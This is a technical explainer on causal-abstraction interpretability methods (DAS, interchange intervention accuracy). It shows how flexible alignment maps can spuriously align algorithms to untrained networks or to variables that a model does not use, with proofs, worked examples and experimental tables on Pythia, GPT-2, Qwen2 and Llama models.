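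The identity map generally scored worst. With the linear maps, IIA for the two equality algorithms fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original paper. With the RevNet, it was close to its maximum at all three layers. The linear results alone suggest that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer, which leaves no separate left equality to swap. A researcher who used RevNets would instead find the equalities at every layer.

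Sutter and colleagues describe the fall as a sign that deeper layers are harder to manipulate with linear transformations. The third layer may still encode the equalities, but in a nonlinear form that only a RevNet can find. The RevNet could also be computing the equalities itself from whatever information about the input the third layer retains. Either would produce a high IIA on the trained network.

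### The same network before training

Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to the network at different points in training, starting with its random weights. They report results mainly for the first layer, using blocks of eight coordinates and the algorithm that stores both equalities. On the random network, the most complex map exceeded an IIA of 0.80, or 0.60 after correcting for a baseline of about 0.50. Simpler maps started lower and improved as the network trained.

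Here the hidden layer had 16 units, a size at which a rotation had failed in the original DAS paper's test on random networks. So a more flexible map, like a wider network, can make it possible to align an algorithm to a random network, and keeping the network small no longer prevents this. Flexibility also helped on the trained network, where one-layer RevNets scored higher as their internal width rose from 1 to 16 and as the block grew.

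Sutter and colleagues found that untrained networks were easier to align at later layers. This is probably because less of the network's random computation lies between the swap and the output, so the map has less to compensate for. Linear maps on the trained network showed the opposite trend. An untrained baseline from the first layer could therefore be too low for a claim about the third.

### The algorithm that no map could fit

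The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 0.50 on the trained network with the identity map, the linear maps and the RevNet. This suggests that even a ten-layer RevNet fails to align some wrong algorithms, but it seems to conflict with the proof that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why.

The RevNet failed on its training data as well as on new inputs, with IIA never passing 0.55 on its own 1.28 million training swaps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it reached an IIA above 0.99 on those swaps. This suggests that it lacked the capacity to fit the larger set.

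They then tested whether the network had discarded the identity of the first object. For each of ten random seeds, they passed 1.28 million random inputs through the network, and they never found two with the same hidden state. The hidden states therefore still contained the information, but the distances between them suggest why it was hard to use. The table gives the smallest distance between the hidden states of two inputs that agree on both equalities, and of two that do not, averaged over the ten seeds.

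| Where | Same equalities | Different equalities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 19 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 27 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 45 |

The network places inputs with the same equalities close together, so a map must magnify tiny differences to tell their first objects apart. The distances vary a lot between seeds (in the "same equalities" column, the standard deviations for the hidden layers are nearly as large as the means), but the gap remains clear. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their RevNet lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. This is plausible, but they do not report a larger RevNet succeeding, which would be the direct test.

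If they are right, the score of 0.50 reflects the RevNet's limits more than the network's algorithm. Failure to align with the first-object algorithm doesn't show that the map is suitably constrained, because RevNets that fail on the first object can still fit the two equalities on a network with random weights. Some maps did partly align with the first-object algorithm in the first half of the network's training, especially at the third layer, but the alignment faded in the second half. That would fit a network that gradually represents inputs more similarly when it no longer needs to distinguish them.

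### Indirect object identification in untrained language models

The second set of experiments used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the algorithm that stores whether a sentence has the form ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer: the third in the two smallest models, the sixth in the 160M model and the twelfth in the 410M model. The block took up half of the hidden state, far more than the single direction in *CausalGym*. Guessing between the two names gives an accuracy of about 0.50.

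Of the four fully trained models, only the 160M and 410M models could do the task, but the RevNet aligned the algorithm to all four. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. Swapping half of an untrained model's hidden state made it switch between "Juana" and "Kristi" exactly as the algorithm predicts. Training and test sentences were different but could share names. When they shared none, the map scored poorly.

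The randomly initialized LLaMA-7B barely beat a dummy classifier that always predicts the majority label. That experiment used a rotation, intervened at the first layer and did not restrict the model to two candidate answers, so it doesn't show that an untrained network would also score low with a RevNet.

In the two smallest models, the RevNet's IIA was lower after training than before, the reverse of the usual order. Sutter and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small models saturate late in training, so their hidden states point in similar directions and the RevNet has trouble extracting the information it needs. If they are right, an untrained network can be unusually easy to align an algorithm to, because its hidden states preserve the input without yet favouring any part of it, and its score is not a lower bound for trained networks.

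### One model through training

Sutter and colleagues also used Pythia's checkpoints to follow the 410M model from random weights to the end of training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. They fitted a linear map and RevNets of one, two, four and eight layers to checkpoints from before and after that point.

The eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its IIA does not show when the model learned the task. The four-layer RevNet did too, except for a clear dip at step 1,000. Sutter and colleagues propose that at this stage the model had overfitted to token frequency and mostly ignored the context. If so, its output would barely depend on the hidden state, and a swap would have little effect. The one-layer and two-layer RevNets reached perfect alignment only as training advanced. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained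 model, and its IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely than the RevNets' IIA did.

Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that this map, too, may partly learn the task. They have the intuition that the linear map is the trustworthy one, but say they cannot justify it formally. A match between a map's IIA and the model's accuracy is not a good reason to trust the map either, because accuracy can be measured without a map, and a small model could fail at the task while still representing the sentence's form.

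In these data, a better measure is how complex a map must be to reach perfect IIA. For the 410M model, the required complexity fell from several RevNet layers at random weights to one by the end of training. This change is visible across the series of maps but not from the eight-layer RevNet alone. However, Sutter and colleagues offer no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

### When the search fails

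For the two smallest models, the alignment maps did not converge until Sutter and colleagues used higher numerical precision and a learning rate ten times larger. Even with these settings, the loss on the 31M model with random weights stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 gradient steps and then dropped suddenly. They trained each map for two passes over a million swaps in batches of 256, or about 7,800 steps. If they had stopped at 5,000, they would probably have recorded a low IIA for the untrained model and taken it as evidence that the method was safe.

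A low score on the untrained network needs as much scrutiny as a high score on the trained one. The alignment map may be unable to exploit random weights, or its training may have stopped too soon. Researchers tune that training until it works on the trained network, and they have little incentive to tune it again for the untrained copy.

The search can also fail on a network that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but the RevNet found no alignment. They attribute this failure to the map's training, since their computing budget did not allow extensive tuning. The other three versions reached perfect alignment.

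### Two algorithms for the same Boolean function

The last task gives a network six objects and asks whether

$$(x_1 = x_2 \,\wedge\, x_3 = x_4) \;\vee\; (x_3 = x_4 \,\wedge\, x_5 = x_6).$$

By the distributive law, this is the same as asking whether the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does, so there are two natural algorithms. The And-Or-And algorithm stores the two conjunctions and then checks whether either is true. The And-Or algorithm stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, and then checks that both hold. The two always give the same answer but store different information. If only the first pair matches, And-Or records the match in its second variable, while both of And-Or-And's variables are false.

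Sutter and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 24 units on this task, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. They chose the swaps so that half changed the answer, which sets the baseline at 0.50. With linear maps, And-Or had higher IIA than And-Or-And, particularly in later layers, where And-Or-And came close to 0.50. With ten-layer RevNets, both algorithms had almost perfect IIA at every layer. On networks with random weights, non-linear maps often reached an IIA above 0.80, as they had in the equality task.

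Smaller RevNets made the choice of algorithm even harder. With one layer and an internal width of only 4, a RevNet was nearly perfect for And-Or-And, but no width gave a perfect score for And-Or at the second layer. The linear maps had favoured And-Or on the same task. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first implement And-Or-And in a simple form and then move to a non-linear one.

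In all these experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore built networks whose algorithm they knew, using a method from earlier work on causal abstraction. They fixed the map to the identity and trained each network instead, so that swapping chosen groups of 12 units in the second layer had the effect one of the two algorithms predicts. They then froze each network and tested it for both algorithms with every kind of map.

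| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps, from layer 2 | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 1.00 | near perfect |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 0.75 | near perfect |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 1.00 | perfect |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 0.65 | perfect |

These are the most informative experiments in the paper because the correct algorithm is known. The simpler maps identified it both times, while the RevNet could not distinguish the two algorithms. But the design favours the simpler maps, because training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons. The identity map assumes this arrangement, and a linear map can easily find it. The simpler maps might have failed on a network that stored its variables along a curve.

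The wrong algorithms also scored well above chance with the simpler maps. An IIA of 0.75 becomes 0.50 after correcting for the baseline of 0.50, so a map no more flexible than a rotation can get halfway from chance to a perfect score for an algorithm that the researchers did not build in. Without the right algorithm's score for comparison, a reader could easily mistake 0.75 for partial success.

### The best run and the average run

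The scores in these experiments do not all summarise their runs in the same way.

| Result | What the score is |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, trained networks | Best of 10 runs, with the mean marked |
| Hierarchical equality, one-layer RevNets of different widths | Mean of 5 runs |
| Hierarchical equality at layer 1 through training, including the 0.80 on random weights | Best of 5 runs |
| Distributive law, trained networks | Best of 10 runs, with the mean marked |
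| Distributive law through training | Best of 5 runs and mean of 5, shown separately |
| Pythia models of four sizes | Apparently single runs |
| Pythia 410M, five versions | Each version shown separately |

The best-known figure for small networks, an IIA above 0.80 on random weights, is the highest score from five runs. The typical run may have scored much lower. When a search can stall and then suddenly succeed, as it did on Pythia, the best score can be far above the mean. For example, if four runs scored 0.50 and the fifth 0.85, the mean would be 0.57.

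Either number can serve as a baseline, depending on what it is meant to check. Researchers who run the search ten times and publish the best map should do the same on the untrained network. If they compare the best trained run with the average untrained one, part of the gap comes only from picking the best run. Sutter and colleagues avoid this within their training curves, where every point is the best of five runs. But their main results on trained networks are the best of ten, so the untrained 0.80, a best of five, is not directly comparable with them.

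Limited compute is a weak reason to run the untrained baseline only once, because all of the Pythia experiments, including the tuning, took about 30 hours in total on a single GPU.

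## Why does a flexible alignment map succeed on a network that never learned the task?

A flexible alignment map can succeed on a network with random weights because of two properties the network has before training. Different inputs produce different hidden states, so each hidden state identifies its input. And for every answer the network can give, some hidden state leads to that answer. A map with enough freedom can therefore use the hidden states to identify the base and source inputs, then produce a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, even if the network does not represent the variable.

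### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues turned this idea into a proof. Suppose the alignment map may be any invertible function. Then any algorithm for a task agrees with any network on every interchange intervention, provided that the network meets five conditions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could write them in a list, even an endless one. All texts meet this condition, and so do all images of a given resolution.
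2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer there is some vector of activations, not necessarily one that any input produces, from which the remaining layers give that answer a higher probability than any other.
4. The network has enough neurons in a suitable order. Each variable needs a neuron of its own, a variable that depends on another needs one in a later layer, and every layer needs at least one spare neuron that stands for no variable.
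5. The network solves the task.

Random weights can satisfy all of these conditions except the last. The fourth is easy to meet, since a layer of 16 units has room for 15 variables and the hierarchical equality algorithm needs two. The first does not strictly hold for the equality networks, because their inputs are vectors of real numbers, which cannot be listed. But researchers train and test a map on a finite set of inputs, and the argument holds for a finite set.

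### How the proof builds the map

The construction is easiest to follow for a single variable at a single layer.

1. Take every hidden state that some input produces, and give each one a code number in each coordinate, so that no two hidden states share a code in any coordinate. The alignment map sends each hidden state to its vector of codes. The codes never run out, because the inputs fit in a list and the real numbers do not.
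2. Let the first coordinate stand for the variable. A swap puts the source's code there and leaves the base's codes in the other coordinates, so the mixed vector identifies both inputs.
3. Unless the base and the source are the same input, no input produces this mixed vector, and the first step has not settled where the inverse map sends it. Run the algorithm on the two inputs with the swap, and send the mixed vector to a hidden state from which the network gives the algorithm's output.
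4. Choose a different destination for each mixed vector, so that the map stays invertible.
5. Extend the map to the rest of the space. Sutter and colleagues give a procedure for this that preserves invertibility.

The fourth step works because each answer has its own region of hidden states. If the network gives "True" a strictly higher probability than any other answer at one hidden state, it also does so at every state close enough, since a small change in the activations changes the probabilities only slightly. Such a region contains uncountably many points, while there are only countably many mixed vectors. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry the earlier values forward.

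In this construction, the first coordinate stands for "the first two inputs are equal" only because it identifies the whole input, which determines whether they are equal. It could equally stand for the identity of the first object or any other property of the input. Whoever builds the map does the algorithm's computation in step 3, by working out the right answer for each pair and storing it as a destination. The network contributes only the last part of its own computation, which divides the hidden space into a region for each answer, and random weights also divide the space.

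As a safeguard, the formal definition of causal abstraction requires the swapped block to hold enough information to determine the variable's value. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues assume that their blocks meet this requirement because transformers keep their inputs distinct. The assumption is reasonable, but the requirement rules out very little because nearly every block meets it.

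### A constructed example with four inputs

The following network is invented, and small enough to check by hand. The input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the task is to output $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The algorithm stores $a$ and then computes the XOR. The network has one hidden layer of two units with arbitrary weights,

$$h = (-1.2 + 1.7a + 0.8b,\;\; 0.3 + 0.5a - 1.2b),$$

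and its readout gives the answer 1 when the first activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden state | Network's answer | Correct answer | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (−0.4, −0.9) | 0 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| 11 | (1.3, −0.4) | 1 | 0 | (4, 4) |

The four hidden states differ, and the network is right on two of the four inputs. Let the first code stand for $a$. The next table gives the algorithm's output for each of the 16 pairs of base and source, using $a$ from the source and $b$ from the base. The bold entries are self-swaps, in which the same input is both base and source.

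| Base | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

With 01 as the base and 10 as the source, the swap produces the codes (3, 2), which belong to no input. The algorithm outputs 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the inverse map should send (3, 2) to a hidden state with a negative first activation, such as (−2, 1). The other 11 off-diagonal pairs work the same way. Six of the 12 mixed vectors need a destination on the positive side of the readout and six on the negative side. Both sides have unlimited room, so the map matches the algorithm on all 12.

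A self-swap replaces the first code of an input, such as 01, with itself. For any invertible map $\phi$, the inverse then returns the original hidden state, because $\phi^{-1}(\phi(h)) = h$, and the network gives its original answer. The four self-swaps therefore reproduce the network's own answers, two of which are right.

The IIA is 12/12 = 1.00 if the test set excludes self-swaps and 14/16 = 0.875 if it includes them. The network's unswapped answer already matches the algorithm's output on 6 of the 12 pairs, so the baseline is 0.50, and correcting for chance leaves the first figure at 1.00.

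No linear alignment map can get all 12 pairs right on this network. After a linear swap, the first activation is a weighted sum of the four base and source bits, plus a constant. With base 00, changing the source from 01 to 11 must raise the answer from 0 to 1, so the source's $a$ must have a positive weight. With base 01, changing the source from 00 to 10 must lower the answer from 1 to 0, so the same weight must be negative.

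A linear map's values on a basis of hidden states determine its values everywhere, so it cannot send each mixed vector to an independently chosen destination. Wider layers loosen this constraint. In a layer of 1,000 units, the projections onto a single direction can take any pattern of values, up to an overall scale, on as many as 1,000 linearly independent hidden states. This is probably part of why rotations began to succeed on random networks in the original DAS experiments once the hidden layer was wide enough.

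### What self-swaps reveal

The theorem does not cover the network in the example, because that network fails the task and so violates the fifth condition. Sutter and colleagues need this condition for the case without any intervention, where the network's output must equal the algorithm's. They justify it by noting that an algorithm that solves a task cannot be a faithful abstraction of a network that doesn't. *Parasite Features* omits the condition when it restates the result more loosely, as a claim that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

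Under the strict definition, an untrained network does not implement the algorithm even when its IIA is 1.00. The perfect scores on randomly initialised Pythia models are consistent with this definition because the test measures whether the network agrees with the algorithm after swaps, and can miss cases where they disagree when nothing is swapped.

Adding self-swaps to the test set at their natural frequency hardly helps. Suppose there are $N$ equally common inputs, the test uses every ordered pair once, and the network answers a share $q$ of the inputs correctly. Self-swaps make up $1/N$ of the pairs, so the highest score that an unrestricted map can reach is

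$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1-q}{N}.$$

For a network at chance on a two-way task ($q = 0.5$), the maximum interchange intervention accuracy is 0.875 with four inputs, 0.995 with 100 and 0.99995 with 10,000. In the equality experiments the inputs are random vectors of real numbers, so a base and a source drawn independently would almost never be the same. Self-swaps, where the base and source are the same input, are informative only if the researcher scores them separately, and that score is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

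Swaps between different inputs that share the variable's value are more revealing. In the example, suppose the base is 01 and the source is 00. Both have $a = 0$, so the algorithm's output for the base should stay 1. The network alone answers 0 for this base but answers 1 after the swap, so replacing a 0 with a 0 has corrected its mistake. The same happens with base 11 and source 10. If a network answers wrongly on its own and the IIA is perfect, some swaps of this kind must correct its answers, which swapping only the variable could not do.

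These repairs work only because the codes carry more than the variable. Suppose the first coordinate held only $a$ and the second held only $b$. Every swap would then produce the hidden vector of a real input, and the network would give its usual answer for that input. For example, swapping $a$ from 10 into 01 would give the hidden state of 11, which the network gets wrong. The map would match the algorithm on 8 of the 16 pairs, which is no better than chance. So a map that isolated the variable perfectly would fail the test on this network, and the map that passes does so because the mixed vector keeps traces of two different inputs.

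Checking that a network solves the task before running DAS excludes untrained networks but not wrong algorithms. If the readout in the example were right on all four inputs, the self-swaps would match as well, and the algorithm that stores $a$ would score 16 out of 16. So would an algorithm that stores $b$, or one that stores whether both bits are 1, since the map can send the 12 mixed vectors wherever the chosen algorithm requires. Once a network solves the task, all five conditions can hold, and the theorem then applies in full to every algorithm that gives the right answers. Researchers therefore still need a control that measures how much the map itself contributes.

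### Do networks keep their inputs distinct?

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the condition that different inputs give different hidden states, at every layer and with probability one. This holds even though attention averages over tokens and normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, operations that look as if they should discard information. Two different states could merge only if some weight took one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of taking it. Because the inputs are countable, so are the pairs that might merge, and the probability that any of them merges is still zero.

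This proof covers only the start of training and considers a layer's activations at all token positions together. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token alone, and that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. The single-token result matters for DAS because DAS often intervenes at only one position in language models.

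Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. Under their assumptions this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights give the prompts different states with probability one. A gradient step updates the weights through another real-analytic function, which cannot map a region with volume into a set with none, so training does not make the states identical either.

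They also looked for collisions in trained models. They recorded the last-token states for 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared every pair, about five billion in all. They counted a pair as a collision if the two states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none in any model at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance for four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
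|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A harder test on two models extended each of the 10 prompts whose states were closest together with every token in the vocabulary, then compared the resulting states, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no two states coincided.

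Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. Still, the result shows that an input can be identified from its hidden states in practice, which the proof about alignment maps assumes is possible.

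Nikolaou and colleagues regard it as good news for interpretability that hidden states preserve the whole prompt. They write that if a probe fails to find something in a hidden state, the cause is not missing information. But an untrained network preserves the whole prompt too, so a successful probe or map is weaker evidence of what the network has learned, as in the dispute over mutual information.

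The small equality networks need a separate argument. The first layer multiplies the 16 input numbers by a 16×16 matrix, which is invertible with probability one if its entries are random. An untrained first layer therefore loses no information, so the alignment map could in principle recover all four objects from its output. Later layers apply a non-linearity such as ReLU, which turns every negative activation into zero and can merge different states. The evidence that these layers keep states distinct is that Sutter and colleagues found no collisions in the trained networks.

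These results show only that hidden states differ. In the trained equality networks, the differences were probably too small for a RevNet to recover the first object's identity.

The results also apply only to hidden states that real prompts produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only in this input-restricted sense. Transformers are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, because their normalisation, their attention and the linear steps in their MLPs can each map different vectors to the same output. Usually no prompt produces the swapped hidden state, so the results don't cover it. This doesn't matter for a single variable at a single layer, since the network only has to give the right answer after the swap. But when an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof also requires later layers to keep the swapped states distinct.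 The theorem assumes this, and the experiments on prompts do not test it.

### Can every answer be reached?

The equality networks have two possible answers, so the condition on outputs requires only that some hidden state produce each answer. The condition is harder to meet for a language model with tens of thousands of tokens. The last layer scores each token by multiplying the hidden state with that token's vector. When there are far more tokens than units, one token's vector can be so surrounded by the others that some other token always scores higher, and then no hidden state can make the model output the surrounded token. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it can break their condition in theory, but cite Grivas and colleagues (2022), who found that such tokens are rare in practice.

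The algorithm also has to produce only the answers its task allows. In the IOI experiments on Pythia, these are the two names in the sentence. At the last layer, the two names only need output vectors with different directions, which random vectors almost always have. At earlier layers, the remaining computation has to pass the change on. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern architectures are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output vector comes from some input vector. This makes it more plausible that a change at a middle layer can lead to either name.

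Reachability can still fail in practice if a network hardly uses the hidden state that the researcher changes. Sutter and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind for the dip in IIA at step 1,000 of the 410M Pythia model's training.

### From a map that exists to a map that training finds

The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the perfect map, or that a RevNet of a given size can express it. The map in the proof is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every ordered pair of different inputs, so 1,000 inputs require 999,000 entries. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on perfect information about the hidden states and the rest of the network.

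A trained RevNet cannot store a table of that size for a large dataset, and because it is continuous, it must send neighbouring vectors to neighbouring places. However, it may need far less than the full table. For the left equality, it could compute from the source's hidden state whether the first two objects match, combine the result with information about the other pair from the base's hidden state, and move the hidden state to the corresponding side of the readout. This short computation would replace the table while relying on the same two properties of the network as the proof. Nobody has shown that RevNets work this way on random networks, but it would explain why they could align the two equalities and not the first object's identity, which takes many more than two values.

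## Can a linear map find a variable that the trained network does not use?

Allowing only linear maps would avoid some of these results, but a linear map can still go wrong on a trained network. No linear map could align the four-input network above, and linear maps did worse than RevNets on untrained language models. In *Parasite Features*, however, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can connect a property of the input to an output that the property does not govern, and that the result passes the swap test on new inputs.

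### A subject's gender and the number of its verb

In English, a subject's gender decides a later pronoun ("he" or "she"), and its number decides the verb ("is" or "are"). Gender has no effect on the verb. Suppose a researcher proposes an algorithm that stores the subject's gender and outputs "is" for a masculine subject and "are" for a feminine one. A competent model does not follow this rule, since it continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

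DAS could support an algorithm even if the network does not use the algorithm's variable. Suppose we add one neuron to a layer of a language model that handles verbs correctly, with activation −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later layer uses this neuron, so the model's output stays the same on every input. An alignment map can pick a direction at 45 degrees between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. When the two subjects differ in gender, a swap along this direction transfers part of that difference to the number direction and changes the verb.

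Real models have no planted neuron, but they contain many directions that happen to separate inputs by some property. Sutter and colleagues call a unit vector $\psi_D$ a discriminative direction if, for some threshold $\delta_D > 0$, the hidden state's projection onto it is above $\delta_D$ for every input with the property and below $-\delta_D$ for every input without it. A direction $\psi_S$ is a steering direction if the model gives one answer whenever the hidden state's projection onto it is above $\delta_S$ and the other whenever it is below $-\delta_S$. A parasite feature is an alignment that uses differences along $\psi_D$ to push the hidden state along $\psi_S$ when the two directions are causally independent in the model.

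Sutter and colleagues define "causally independent" only informally. They suggest two signs that directions are independent. The directions may concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one may not shift the other's decision boundary. Neither sign is necessary for independence, so whether a feature counts as parasitic depends partly on what the researcher already believes about the task.

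### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions:

1. The model has a steering direction for the output.
2. It has a discriminative direction for the input property.
3. The two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart, compared with the distance that the swap has to cover along the steering direction. The two directions must also not coincide.

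The third condition is an inequality. Let the gap be the smallest distance between any hidden state and the steering threshold, the spread the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs of the same group, and $m$ the largest projection of any hidden state onto $\psi_S$, ignoring its sign. Then

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{m + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}.$$

With $\rho = \psi_D \cdot \psi_S$, the map in the proof reads along $w = \psi_D$ and writes along

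$$c = (1 - \lambda\rho)\,\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S.$$

Each unit of difference along $\psi_D$ then moves the hidden state by $k = \rho + \lambda(1-\rho^2)$ units along $\psi_S$, and we can make $k$ as large as necessary by choosing $\lambda$. Two inputs from the same group differ by at most the spread, so $k$ times the spread must stay below the gap, or the swap could change an answer it should preserve. Inputs from different groups differ by more than $2\delta_D$, so $k$ times $2\delta_D$ must be at least $m + \delta_S$, which is enough to move any hidden state across to the other answer. The inequality guarantees that some $k$ satisfies both conditions.

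An invented example makes this concrete. The hidden state has two numbers, $g$ for gender and $n$ for verb number. Feminine subjects have $g$ between 1.0 and 1.2, and masculine subjects have $g$ between −1.2 and −1.0. Every subject is singular, so $n$ lies between −2.0 and −1.5. The model outputs "are" when $n$ is above 0.5 and "is" when it is below −0.5. With $\delta_D = 0.9$, the left side of the inequality is 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 and the right side is 2.5 / 1.8 = 1.4, so the condition holds. Let $k = 2$, which gives the map

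$$(g,\; n) \mapsto (g,\; n - 2g).$$

Take a masculine base with state (−1.0, −1.8) and a feminine source with state (1.1, −1.6). The base's new coordinates are (−1.0, 0.2), and the swap changes them to (1.1, 0.2). Undoing the map gives $n = 0.2 + 2 \times 1.1 = 2.4$, and the model outputs "are". The swapped block holds only gender, so inspecting it would reveal no problem. The false link is in the other coordinate, $n - 2g$, which the swap holds fixed, so any change in $g$ forces a change in $n$.

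A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a difference between inputs. When $g$ and $n$ are perpendicular, it can pass on at most half of a difference in gender. In the example, swapping along the direction halfway between $g$ and $n$ gives $n = -0.65$, and the model still outputs "is". Sutter and colleagues prove a separate theorem for rotations, which requires $\delta_D$ to exceed $m + \delta_S$ and also limits how much inputs of the same group may vary. It is therefore harder for a rotation to find a variable that the network does not use, but it can do so when the irrelevant property separates the inputs widely enough.

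The linear theorem also requires that the network already solve the algorithm's task, as the theorem about unrestricted maps does, but its three conditions omit this premise. For two inputs of the same group, the proof shows that the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the answer was right before the swap. With two feminine subjects, the gender algorithm outputs "are", while the network outputs "is" both before and after the swap. In their experiment, Sutter and colleagues set the target for same-gender pairs to no change, so the score does not count this failure. A simple accuracy check would reveal the problem with the gender algorithm, but a parasite feature is harder to detect when the network already gives every right answer.

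### The constructed task in three language models

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map that rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. They swapped only the first coordinate. For a block of one coordinate, this class of maps can produce every swap that a full linear map can, although they describe it as only marginally more expressive than rotations. Such a swap depends only on $w$ and $c$, which always lie in a common plane. The rotation can align that plane with the first two coordinates, and the small linear map can then produce any $w$ and $c$ whose product is 1.

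The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences in which every subject was singular, and tested on 50 others. The interventions changed the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to, at the last token of the subject. The score is *CausalGym*'s log odds-ratio.

In Pythia-1B, the rotation-plus-linear map made gender control the verb at many layers, most strongly at layer 4. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. The results also varied by layer in two other models.

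| Layer | GPT-2 Medium, rotation | GPT-2 Medium, rotation plus linear | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation plus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 17 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

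In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 17 (a score of 2.83), and the extra linear step helped at nearly every layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation alone reached 2.53, a factor of about 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in that model, but it is hard to see what else the rotation could have found, since English does not use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

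The GPT-2 figures also show a weakness in the search. The rotation-plus-linear class includes every rotation, so its best map must fit at least as well as the best rotation. Yet the map found in that class scored less than half as high as the rotation at layers 13 to 17. Either training stopped short of the best map, or the map overfitted the 400 training pairs.

### The carry in two-digit addition

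The second task tests a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed, whereas no researcher would propose that gender controls verb number. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 test suite, suggests that a language model adds two-digit numbers by summing the ones digits and the tens digits separately, storing whether the ones digits produce a carry, and adding one to the tens if they do.

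For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 per cent of these sums right, but earlier work with the benchmark had failed to align the carry with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues trained the rotation-plus-linear map on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the prompt and tested it on 1,000 others. The map succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

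Sutter and colleagues tested whether the slightly richer map succeeded because it found a representation that rotations miss. This reading is plausible because the model solves the task, the algorithm is reasonable, and rotations are known to miss some representations. For the test, they kept the carry as the input property but changed its supposed effect on the output. They trained maps for which a difference in carry should move the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. None of these amounts is correct for addition, yet at layer 20 the maps reached an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent for every amount from 1 to 10.

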